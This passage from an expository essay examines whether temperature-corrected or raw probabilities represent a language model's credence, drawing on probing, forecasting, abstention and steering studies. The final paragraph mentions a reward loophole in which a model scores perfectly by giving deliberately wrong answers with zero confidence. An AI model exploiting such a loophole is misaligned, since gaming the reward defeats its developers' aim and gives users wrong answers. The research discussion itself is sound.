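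The result also depended partly on the researchers' settings. Their training rule pulls the probabilities toward an even spread wherever the model's top token was wrong, and a weight controls how strongly. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113. The researchers preferred 0.5 because results on a set of trivia questions began to get worse at 0.6.

The classifier with extra features is older, and appears in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020). They used a question-answering version of T5, then among the largest public models. Their classifier was a set of decision trees whose inputs were the model's confidence, how evenly it spread its probability over the candidate answers, how predictable the question's wording was to the model, and the lengths of the input and output. They fitted both the trees and a single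 temperature on some datasets and tested them on others.

| Test questions | ECE before | One temperature | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar multiple-choice sets | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| A harder multiple-choice exam | 0.144 | 0.075 | 0.088 |
| Finding the answer in a passage | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.103 |

The trees used much more information and still did worse on both kinds of multiple-choice question. A correction that draws more on the training tasks may introduce more errors on other tasks.

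Researchers count even a single fitted number as outside help. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes its setting as training-free and says this rules out fitting a temperature on labelled examples. Sicilia and colleagues note that their slope and intercept need data from each new domain, so the corrected model no longer works "zero-shot", or without examples from the task.

### Reading information out or putting it in

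Researchers who study the insides of language models ran into the same problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the model may represent the property, or the probe may have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task if the internal state still identifies the input.

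"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" proposes a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and the same kind of probe is trained to predict it. The model can't already represent random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
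|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score using much less information from the model.

A similar control for recalibration would shuffle the record of right and wrong answers, so that the model's confidence has nothing to do with its success. In the running example, 70% of the answers at each confidence level would then be marked right. Platt scaling would turn every probability into 0.70, and the ECE would be zero. On the real record, Platt scaling gives 0.80 and 0.60, and the ECE is also zero, so the correction has no selectivity as measured by ECE. The Brier scores do differ, at 0.200 for the real record and 0.210 for the shuffled one. That difference of 0.010 is the model's contribution if the data's contribution is counted first.

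The worry that a probe might memorize also applies to the added layer and the decision trees, but not to a temperature, which is one number and can't memorize anything. One result for the layer is somewhat reassuring. When Xie and colleagues replaced it with a linear function, the ECE on MMLU was 0.140 instead of 0.125, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the layer's flexibility.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. In a control task, "love" would have to be always a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy is pure memorization. A shuffled record is open to much the same objection, because few models have confidence entirely unrelated to their success. Beating this control therefore shows that the model contributed something, but does not show that the contribution was a credence.

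### Whether one temperature fits every task

Whether a correction carries over to new tasks is another kind of evidence about whether the corrected probabilities belong to the model. A correction that works on every task looks like a fact about the model, just as a constant error is a fact about a speedometer. But if each task needs its own correction, the analyst seems to be supplying knowledge of the tasks.

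In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) found that temperatures fitted on two tasks fell on opposite sides of 1. BALAR is a program that helps a language model question a user before answering. It keeps a probability for each possible answer and updates these as the user replies. On 140 medical cases, the fitted temperature was above 1 for all five models tested, so the probabilities were too extreme. On 100 detective cases, three of the same models had temperatures below 1, so their probabilities were not extreme enough. Scaling helped every time, but a temperature borrowed from the medical cases would have made those three models' probabilities on the detective cases even less extreme. Echarghaoui and colleagues warn against assuming that one global temperature carries over.

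These temperatures, however, correct the combined output of the language model and BALAR. The model only labels possibilities as likely, neutral or unlikely. BALAR converts the labels to weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and calculates the probabilities, treating separate pieces of evidence as independent. A fitted temperature may therefore be correcting for BALAR's assumptions. The model's final answer also often differs from the one BALAR rates most probable, so it would be odd to call the corrected probability the model's credence. On the detective cases with Qwen2.5-32B, BALAR's most probable answer was right 63% of the time, while the model's final answer was right only 47% of the time.

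Models that output probabilities directly show the same instability. Joy's study showed that Laya's software divides the logits by 0.5 when a question has eleven or more options, which makes the model more confident. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted new temperatures on different questions and found that the published probabilities for that group needed a further temperature of 4.20, for a combined temperature of 2.10 (0.5 × 4.20). On the new questions, the stored setting sharpened probabilities that it should have flattened.

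*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports similar trouble with temperatures fitted separately for each type of question. Many of those for its trained Qwen models were below 1 and did not always carry over to the benchmark, so the researchers replaced every temperature below 1 with 1. This cautious policy reflects their judgment about which mistake is worse, not anything in the model.

In a milder case, Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.35 on one group of multiple-choice datasets, when the best value for the test datasets was 1.13. A raw probability of 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.93 at those temperatures, respectively. Researchers sometimes assume that a fitted temperature will carry over to new tasks. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), for example, fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 questions about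 latitude and used it in all its later experiments.

The same question arises on a smaller scale when the wording of a text changes. One can fit a temperature on the original texts, apply it to edited versions, and compare the result with a temperature fitted on the edited versions. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) sets up this comparison for French texts with light and heavy edits. The advantage of the refitted temperature measures how much the analyst gains from knowing how the text was edited.

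Poor transfer is weaker evidence against an underlying credence than it first appears. Return to the model of Lindley and colleagues, in which beliefs have a variance of τ² around their average for true or false statements, and outputs scatter around the beliefs with a variance of σ². If the beliefs are calibrated, the right temperature is

$$T = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Suppose the slips are equally large on every topic, with σ² = 1. On a topic where τ² = 1, the fitted temperature is 2. On one where τ² = 4, because the model has learned some of the material very well, it is 1.25. The model needs two temperatures even though its beliefs are calibrated and it misreports them in the same way on both topics. An analyst who wants to recover the beliefs has to know how varied they are on each topic, which depends on the task as well as the model.

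This explanation can't account for a temperature below 1, though, which requires either that the outputs systematically understate the beliefs or that the beliefs themselves are underconfident. To explain both the medical and the detective cases, a defender therefore needs at least two sources of distortion, and each added source makes the underlying credence harder to check. On balance, the evidence from transfer favours the view that the model and the correction form a new forecaster, although the adaptive temperatures are an exception.

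### A test that varies reliability on its own

The tasks in these studies differ in many ways, so a change in temperature has many possible explanations. Kumaran and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment that would vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength, but they did not run it.

A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose the true evidence is either +1 or −1, equally often, and the model's internal reading d is the truth plus noise with a standard deviation of s. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds that the truth is +1 are

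$$\ln\frac{P(+1 \mid d)}{P(-1 \mid d)} = \frac{2d}{s^2}$$

A reading of 1 therefore means different things in different conditions. The model might output the log-odds, which already account for the noise, or the raw reading d, which does not.

| | Clear images (s = 1) | Noisy images (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer with a reading of 1 is right | 88% | 62% |
| Temperature needed if the model outputs log-odds | 1 | 1 |
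| Temperature needed if it outputs raw readings | 0.5 | 2 |

If post-training also exaggerated every output by a fixed factor, the two temperatures in each row would grow by that factor, so they could still be compared.

If a given logit difference corresponds to the same accuracy at every noise level, the model already accounts for how reliable the images are, and a single temperature only has to undo a fixed distortion. This would be the best evidence so far that a correction can reveal a credence the model already has. If accuracy at a given logit difference instead falls as the images get noisier, the logits reflect the strength of the evidence but not its reliability, and an analyst who fits a temperature for each noise level is supplying the information about reliability.

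Neither result would be fully decisive. A model might have a credence but be wrong about how noisy the images are, which would look the same as failing to consider noise. It might also adjust only partly for the noise. Kumaran and colleagues say that telling these possibilities apart will take quantitative model comparison as well as looking at the pattern of results. A clear result for contrast patches would still leave open what happens when the model recalls the dates of battles, where no one can vary how reliable its memory is.

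### Corrected forecasts in forecasting systems

Systems that forecast world events already apply these corrections routinely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several language model agents search the news and forecast independently, a supervising agent searches further to settle their disagreements, and a last step multiplies the log-odds of the resulting forecast by √3, or about 1.73. The paper calls this step Platt scaling. Because it has no intercept, it is the same as applying a temperature of about 0.58, and it raises a forecast of 0.60 to 0.67.

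They compared the Brier scores of several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. Without correction, the score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Experienced human superforecasters scored 0.1110 on these questions. The correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, but the final difference is not statistically significant. When fitted on other data, Platt scaling kept about half of the gain, and isotonic regression, which has more to fit, kept much less.

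Alur and colleagues took the factor of √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts, not from the language models or their record, to avoid overfitting the benchmark. It achieved nearly all the gain of a factor fitted to the answers. The analyst supplied almost no data about the model, only a general expectation that combined forecasts are underconfident.

Alur and colleagues attribute the gain to correcting a bias. They write that language models hedge toward 0.5, probably because of RLHF, and may assign 0.95 to a certainty because something unexpected could happen. (Kadavath and colleagues suspected the same kind of training of making models overconfident.) On this account, the agents have more information than their stated probabilities reflect, and the correction recovers it. But research on human crowds showed that averages of several forecasts tend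 to be too close to 0.5 even when each forecast is sound, and the human results suggest that this is happening here too. Alur and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should also correct the superforecasters. The best factor for the human medians was 1.72, almost exactly √3, which RLHF cannot explain. The best factor for the AI system was 2.27, so the language models may add some hedging of their own.

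Alur and colleagues credit the improved score to "the AIA Forecaster", the whole system with the correction included. This fits the new-forecaster view, although their explanation of the gain sounds like the view that a correction uncovers a credence. They regard the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast as the main source of its quality, because the correction helps only when the forecast is already on the right side of 0.5.

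An improvement from Platt scaling in one forecasting system may not carry over to another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied it to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and tested the result on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Probabilities that should have added up to 1 also moved further from that total, with violations rising by 28%.

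The method that worked goes further than any in the earlier ranking. Yuan and colleagues trained a second language model to revise the forecaster's probabilities for a group of related questions together, using both the probabilities and the forecaster's written reasoning. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they gave the second model only the questions and probabilities, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain thus came from reconsidering the reasoning behind the forecasts, which no function of the original probability can do.

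## Which probability the model acts on

A correction can improve a model's scores and carry over to new tasks even if nothing the model does depends on the corrected number. But we expect a belief to guide action as well as fit the world. If a model answers, abstains and bets like someone who is 80% sure, we have a reason to call 0.80 its credence that a calibration record alone can't provide.

### The criterion of use

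Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a state inside a language model a belief. The state should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, it should be roughly coherent, and the same method should read it in every subject area. The fourth condition, use, is that the model draws on the state as one draws on a belief when it produces its output. A state can meet each condition to varying degrees.

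One way to test whether a model uses an internal state is to change the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In Herrmann and Levinstein's toy example, a model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If an experimenter shifts that representation toward false and the model starts to recommend a newspaper, it was probably using the representation.

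The criterion can also separate raw from corrected probabilities. Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one, and gets 0 if it abstains. With a credence of p in its answer, it should expect p − (1−p)λ points from answering, so it should answer only if

$$p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.90. The model from the opening example has a raw probability of 0.95 and a corrected one of 0.80, so it should answer if it acts on the raw number and abstain if it acts on the corrected one. The two numbers lead to different decisions only when the penalty is between 4 and 19. With a smaller penalty the model should answer whichever number it uses, and with a larger one it should abstain.

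Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal a model's beliefs, because a model can't receive the winnings and might not care about them if it could. They prefer to look inside the model. Their objection is a good reason not to assume that any single bet reflects the model's beliefs, but a model might still try to score points because its instructions tell it to. A harder problem is that behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. Two models with the same beliefs could say opposite things if one aims to inform and the other to deceive.

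### Abstention in four phases

The most thorough test of use so far comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and fitted each model's temperature on a separate set of 1,000. The experiment had four phases:

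1. The models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the corrected probability of the chosen option and, in a separate step, asked each model how confident it was.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal state while it answered 500 of the questions.
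4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

In the second phase, confidence from the first phase predicted which questions a model would decline. For GPT-4o, its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. For Gemma, the fitted equation was

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{abstain})}{P(\text{answer})} = 2.69 - 5.58\,c - 0.84\,d$$

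where c is the corrected probability and d is the share of GPT-4o's repeated attempts that got the question right. Gemma is as likely to abstain as to answer where the right-hand side is zero. At the average d of 0.66, that is a corrected probability of about 0.384, which the paper's graph marks as 38.6%.

The third phase used steering, adding a fixed pattern of activity to a model's internal state as it runs. Kumaran and colleagues computed the pattern by subtracting Gemma's average state on 25 low-confidence questions from its average state on 25 high-confidence ones. Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time. Adding the pattern at full strength reduced abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma chose to answer changed much less, from 59.2% with the strongest steering toward low confidence to 53.7% with the strongest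 steering toward high confidence.

The criterion of use calls for this kind of intervention, and the result shows that a graded internal state controls whether Gemma answers. It is less clear that this state is confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best option and the probability of abstaining. Because Gemma always gave its most probable response, that gap determined whether it abstained. A pattern that widens the gap would therefore reduce abstention even if it encoded only a reluctance to abstain. The experiment also can't show whether Gemma acts on raw or corrected probabilities, because strengthening the pattern raises confidence on both scales.

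### Why a better fit does not reveal the scale

Corrected probabilities predicted abstention better than raw ones in all four models. For GPT-4o, a fit using the question's difficulty and other features had a pseudo-R² of 0.044, where 0 means the fit predicts abstention no better than the average rate does. Adding the raw probability raised it to 0.063, and adding the corrected probability instead raised it to 0.153. For Qwen, adding the raw probability did not measurably improve the fit. These results are consistent with the models using something like the corrected probability, but don't establish this.

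But a logistic fit works best when equal steps in its input have equal effects on the log-odds of abstaining. Suppose a model acts directly on its answer-logit difference, without ever computing a probability, and each extra unit cuts the odds of abstaining by the same factor. With two options and GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1, this would give the following numbers.

| Answer-logit difference | Raw probability | Corrected probability |
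|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The two steps have the same effect on abstention. They are nearly equal on the corrected scale, at 0.23 and 0.15, but on the raw scale they are 0.48 and 0.02. The corrected probability would therefore fit abstention better even though the model used neither number. Kumaran and colleagues report that the advantage remained after they standardized both measures, and they take this to rule out an artefact of scaling. But standardizing only shifts and stretches a scale evenly, so it can't remove the bunching of raw probabilities near 1.

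The abstention threshold can also be written on either the raw or the corrected scale. If Gemma's three other options share the remaining probability equally, abstaining below a corrected 0.386 at its temperature of 5.1 is the same as abstaining below a raw 0.89. With four options, temperature scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence, so some of the better fit may come from a better ranking.

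### Thresholds in the instructions

The fourth phase is more informative because the instruction supplies an external scale. A model that applies the threshold to its corrected probabilities should be as likely to abstain as to answer when the corrected probability equals the threshold. To test how closely each model matched this, the researchers fitted abstention to the threshold and the corrected probability together, then divided the weight on the corrected probability by the weight on the threshold. A ratio of 1 means that a one-point rise in the corrected probability offsets a one-point rise in the threshold.

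| Model | Fitted temperature | Phase 2: confidence at which it is undecided | Phase 4: weight on confidence relative to threshold | Phase 4: threshold at which it is undecided, given 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 38.6% | 0.66 | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 29.3 | 74.2% | 1.05 | 75.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 4.9 | 67.5% | 1.49 | 67.1% |

For all four models, a corrected probability of 0.80 corresponds to a raw probability above 0.99. A model acting on raw probabilities would therefore have given such answers at every threshold up to 90%. Instead, the models were undecided at thresholds between 46% and 76%. These are closer to the corrected probability than to the raw one, but still below it, so the models were more cautious than the corrected probability warrants, though DeepSeek looks almost ideal.

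These results support the corrected scale less strongly than they appear to. The figures in the last column leave out the effect of difficulty, which amounts to assuming the hardest possible question. At average difficulty, the published coefficients put Gemma's undecided point at about 62% and DeepSeek's at about 96%. The models also shifted only gradually from answering to abstaining as the threshold rose. At a fixed confidence, the threshold has to rise by 86 points for GPT-4o's fitted chance of abstaining to go from 20% to 80%. For DeepSeek it has to rise by 109 points, which is more than the whole scale.

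The prompt that worked for the other models had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Gemma answered only 55.1% of the questions correctly, so if it had been acting on corrected probabilities, it would have abstained often at much lower thresholds. Its behavior was closer to what we would expect if it were acting on its raw probabilities. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The weight of 0.66 comes from that prompt. Gemma's parameters and fitted temperature were the same under both prompts, so the probability scale it seemed to act on depended partly on the prompt's wording.

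### A 60% threshold that withheld good answers

The July 2026 study that found the four signatures in answer logits includes another abstention test. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image from the contrast task again, along with its earlier answer, and asked whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. They told the model to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being right, and added that abstaining would disappoint the user.

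Qwen had been right on 92.2% of the trials, but it abstained on 87.7% of the trials. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, and the answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time.

Qwen was very good at choosing which questions to answer. A rule that withheld the same number of answers, starting with those that had the smallest logit differences, would have agreed with Qwen on 91.6% of trials and raised the accuracy of the given answers by only 0.05 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal in this sense. But it was far from optimal if the 60% threshold is taken literally. That threshold corresponds to gaining 1 point for a correct answer and losing 1.5 for a wrong one. With that scoring, answering every question would have earned about 0.81 points per question, while Qwen's policy earned 0.12.

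If Qwen had withheld only answers with less than a 60% chance of being right, fewer than 60% of the withheld answers would have been right. The totals suggest that Qwen ranked its answers well but did not apply the threshold to calibrated probabilities, though there are several other ways to explain them.

One explanation for the extra abstention is that Qwen applied the threshold to its raw probabilities, which were probably too low on this task. With difficulty held fixed, each unit of logit difference multiplied the odds of being right by about 62, but it multiplies the raw odds by only 2.7. By that rough measure, answers with a raw probability of 0.60 were right about 84% of the time. This explains some of the extra abstention but probably not all, because answers below 0.60 should then have been right less than 84% of the time, and they were right 91.2% of the time.

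Qwen may also have been cautious. Someone who believes an answer is 90% likely to be right might still withhold it if asked whether she really wants to commit, and the warning about disappointing the user may not have been enough to offset this. Or the percentage in the prompt may have had little effect. The researchers settled on 60% after finding that Qwen nearly always answered under more permissive prompts and nearly always abstained under stricter ones. This looks more like a response to the tone of the request than to a percentage. Abstaining was also always option B, so a preference for that letter would have shifted the threshold without disrupting the ranking. Finally, Qwen may have relied on a different kind of confidence, such as the figure it would have stated if asked.

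### Stated confidence and answer logits

Some evidence supports that last possibility. In the four-phase experiment, the models' stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than their corrected logits did, with an AUROC of 0.533 to 0.604 against 0.631 to 0.746. Yet stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the corrected logits, and the corrected logits helped after they controlled for stated confidence. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43.

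An analyst can calibrate both the probabilities from a model's logits and its stated confidence, so there may be no single number to correct. Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence to 0.032 or less in every model, which was lower than the ECE of the corrected logits. The same answer can therefore have two corrected probabilities, perhaps 0.80 from the logits and 0.65 from the stated confidence. Both can be well calibrated because each is an average over a different group of answers, so good calibration is no reason to call one of them, rather than the other, the model's credence.

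Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence and corrected logits serve different functions. Four models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show each answer to a user. Across eight pairings of model and benchmark, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, typically by 0.13 AUROC. For corrected logits, the typical difference was only 0.02.

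Stated confidence could produce a gap like this even if it were only an estimate of accuracy. If the models withheld answers whenever that estimate was low, it would predict the decision better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the corrected logits. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

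If that is right, the criterion of use and the criterion of accuracy favour different numbers. Stated confidence is closely tied to what the model does but predicts poorly whether it is right. The corrected logits are better predictors of whether it is right, but they account for only part of what it does. A defender of an underlying credence can reply that the same is true of people, since a surgeon's willingness to operate depends on her nerve as well as on her estimate of success. On this reply, the logits reflect the credence, and readiness to commit is more like nerve. That is reasonable, but an observed threshold then depends on both credence and readiness to commit, and researchers would have to separate the two before they could infer the credence from the threshold.

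In Gemma 3, Kumaran and colleagues found that the internal state just before the answer still predicted later abstention well, with an AUROC of 0.77, after they accounted for both measures. They don't know what extra information that state contains.

### Bets at varied odds

An experiment could distinguish the views using the earlier lottery comparison, in which caution cancels out. For each question, the model would choose between getting a point if its answer is right and getting a point if it wins a lottery, with the chance of winning rising from 1% to 99%. The chance at which the model switches to the lottery is its switch point. Repeating the experiment with penalties for wrong answers, as in the scoring rule above, would show how much caution affects the model's choices.

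| What guides the choice | Switch point for a raw 0.95 | Switch point for a raw 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| The raw probability | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| The corrected probability | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Only a ranking of answers | No stable point | No stable point |

Switch points near the first row would favour the new-forecaster view, and those near the second row would favour the view that the correction uncovers a credence, especially if the researchers fitted the correction without looking at the bets. If the model acts only on a ranking of its answers, it should still prefer its surest answers, but its switch points should move with the wording or with the other questions in the batch.

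Besides varying the wording and the order of the options, the researchers should first offer bets on events with known chances. A model that gets these wrong doesn't understand how the bets work, so its bets on history questions are weak evidence of its confidence. Comparing subjects would be a further test. If the model's switch points differed between history and chemistry in the same way as its success rates, the model would already contain the information that an analyst adds by fitting a temperature to each subject.

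In the closest study so far, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and let them answer or abstain. Over that range, the minimum confidence at which answering is rational rises from 9% to 99%, but the models hardly changed how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, it should have abstained whenever its confidence was below 91%, yet its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

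These results count against the idea that models act on their stated confidence as a probability. They don't conflict with the finding that stated confidence predicts abstention, since a number can predict which answers a model withholds even if the model doesn't move its threshold as the stakes change. They are harder to reconcile with the four-phase experiment, where models did respond to thresholds, possibly because those prompts stated the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues left the models to work it out from the penalty. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model's internal probability might match its decisions better than its stated confidence does. If a model's raw probability were 0.999, answering would be the right choice given that probability at every penalty they tried.

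In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked fictional coins on their judgments. Judgments backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those backed by small bets were much less reliable. Stakes therefore help rank judgments by confidence, but inferring the level of confidence requires an assumption about the model's attitude to risk. At even odds, a bettor who cares only about expected winnings should stake everything whether her credence is 0.80 or 0.95. One who maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth should stake a share of 2p − 1, where p is her credence, which is 60% at 0.80 and 90% at 0.95. A 60% stake could therefore come from a bettor who maximizes expected log wealth and has a credence of 0.80, or from a more cautious one with a credence of 0.95.

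Advice can take the place of a lottery. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, models answered two-way questions and then heard that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. If the first model's credence in its answer is p and an independent adviser with accuracy a disagrees, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the first answer is right as

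$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}$$

The model should change its answer when a, the adviser's accuracy, is greater than p, the model's probability that its own answer is right. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the model should keep its answer if it acts on 0.95 and change it if it acts on 0.80. The researchers compared Gemma 3 12B with an ideal observer who starts from the corrected probability, and found that Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight relative to supporting advice. Repeating the comparison with an observer who starts from the raw probability would help to show which probability Gemma acts on. But the point at which Gemma switches would also depend on whether it could see its first answer. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it, although its initial probabilities were the same in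 both cases.

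## Corrections built into the model or made by the forecaster itself

In most of the cases so far, the correction sits outside the model, in a script that an analyst runs on its output. Moving it inside takes very little work. Just before the softmax, a language model multiplies its final internal state, a list of numbers x, by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, so

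$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Wx}{T}\right) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{W}{T}\,x\right)$$

The left side is the old model with a correction, and the right side is a new, uncorrected model whose final matrix an engineer has divided by T. If the model also adds constants to its logits, the engineer must divide those too. In the opening example, dividing by 2.12 gives a model whose raw probability is 0.80 where the old model's was 0.95. An analyst who fitted a temperature to the new model on the same calibration set would get 1.

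### Whether it matters where the constant is stored

It would be odd if moving one constant from a script into the weights changed whose credence 0.80 is. Someone who thinks corrections uncover credences can say it doesn't, because both models compute the same x, and if the credence lies there, both had a credence of 0.80 all along. But by the same reasoning, if the engineer divided by 10 and the model output 0.57, both would have had a credence of 0.57 all along, so defenders of this view need other evidence for 0.80. On the ordering view, the engineer has only relabelled the model's confidence, at least when there are two options.

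The identity is most awkward for the view that the model and the correction form a new forecaster, because the two are now a single file. A defender can say that the edited model is a different model, with a credence of 0.80 that the old one lacked. But the two models would then have different beliefs despite being identical up to the final multiplication. The defender can also say that storage never mattered, because the forecaster was always the whole procedure that turns questions into probabilities. That is more plausible, but it means that what counts as "the model alone" depends on which steps of the procedure someone chooses to include.

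T is one fitted number among billions. Developers also fit the other weights to data, often by minimizing the same log loss, and post-training often uses graded answers. The fact that T came from an answer key is therefore a weak objection to counting it as part of the model.

The edit's effect on the model's behaviour is a better guide. If the software always picks the top token, the edited model writes the same text as before, including any claim to be "95% sure", and abstains on the same questions. By the criterion of use, the engineer has changed the probabilities but not the model's beliefs. Sampling at temperature 1 does produce more varied text after the edit, but a user can undo that by setting the sampling temperature to 0.47.

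### Neurons that act like a temperature

Training can also build something like a temperature into a model without an engineer's help. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how "entropy neurons" in a model's last layer do this. Before multiplying its internal state by W to produce the logits, the model divides the state by a measure of its overall size. An entropy neuron adds a large amount to the state in directions that W maps to nearly zero. This has little direct effect on any logit, but it makes the state larger, so the model divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

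Write h for the state without the neuron's contribution and n for the contribution, both centred on zero. If W ignores n completely and n is at right angles to h, the neuron divides the logits by

$$T = \frac{\lVert h+n\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\lVert n\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}}$$

A temperature of 2.12 would require a contribution 1.87 times as large as the rest of the state.

GPT-2 Small's final matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in that 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first letting the standardization respond and then holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen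 neurons but a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the neuron's effect. Models from four other families, including LLaMA2 7B, also have entropy neurons.

One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when a passage repeats, which makes the next token easy to predict. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage and held the neuron at its average activation on the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%.

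A raw probability may therefore already include a correction. It would be odd to say that GPT-2's real confidence is the higher figure it would give with this neuron suppressed, so rescaling the logits can't by itself make an external temperature foreign to a model. But the neuron's effect depends on the text, while a fitted temperature is the same for every question. Training also shaped the neuron to predict the next token, which doesn't necessarily make the model's answers to questions calibrated.

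Some other neurons reduce confidence in a way that no temperature could reproduce. They move the model's predictions toward each token's overall frequency in the training text, which can change how the tokens rank by probability.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

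$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when the stated probability q equals the true probability p, so the model earns the most on average by stating p. Its expected reward is then p², so it also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the model earns 0.64 on average by stating 0.80 and 0.6175 by stating 0.95.

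Log loss would not work here, because a certainly wrong answer given with confidence 0 would earn 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, given with confidence 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. Damani and colleagues warn of a similar loophole in earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone, since a model could score perfectly by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

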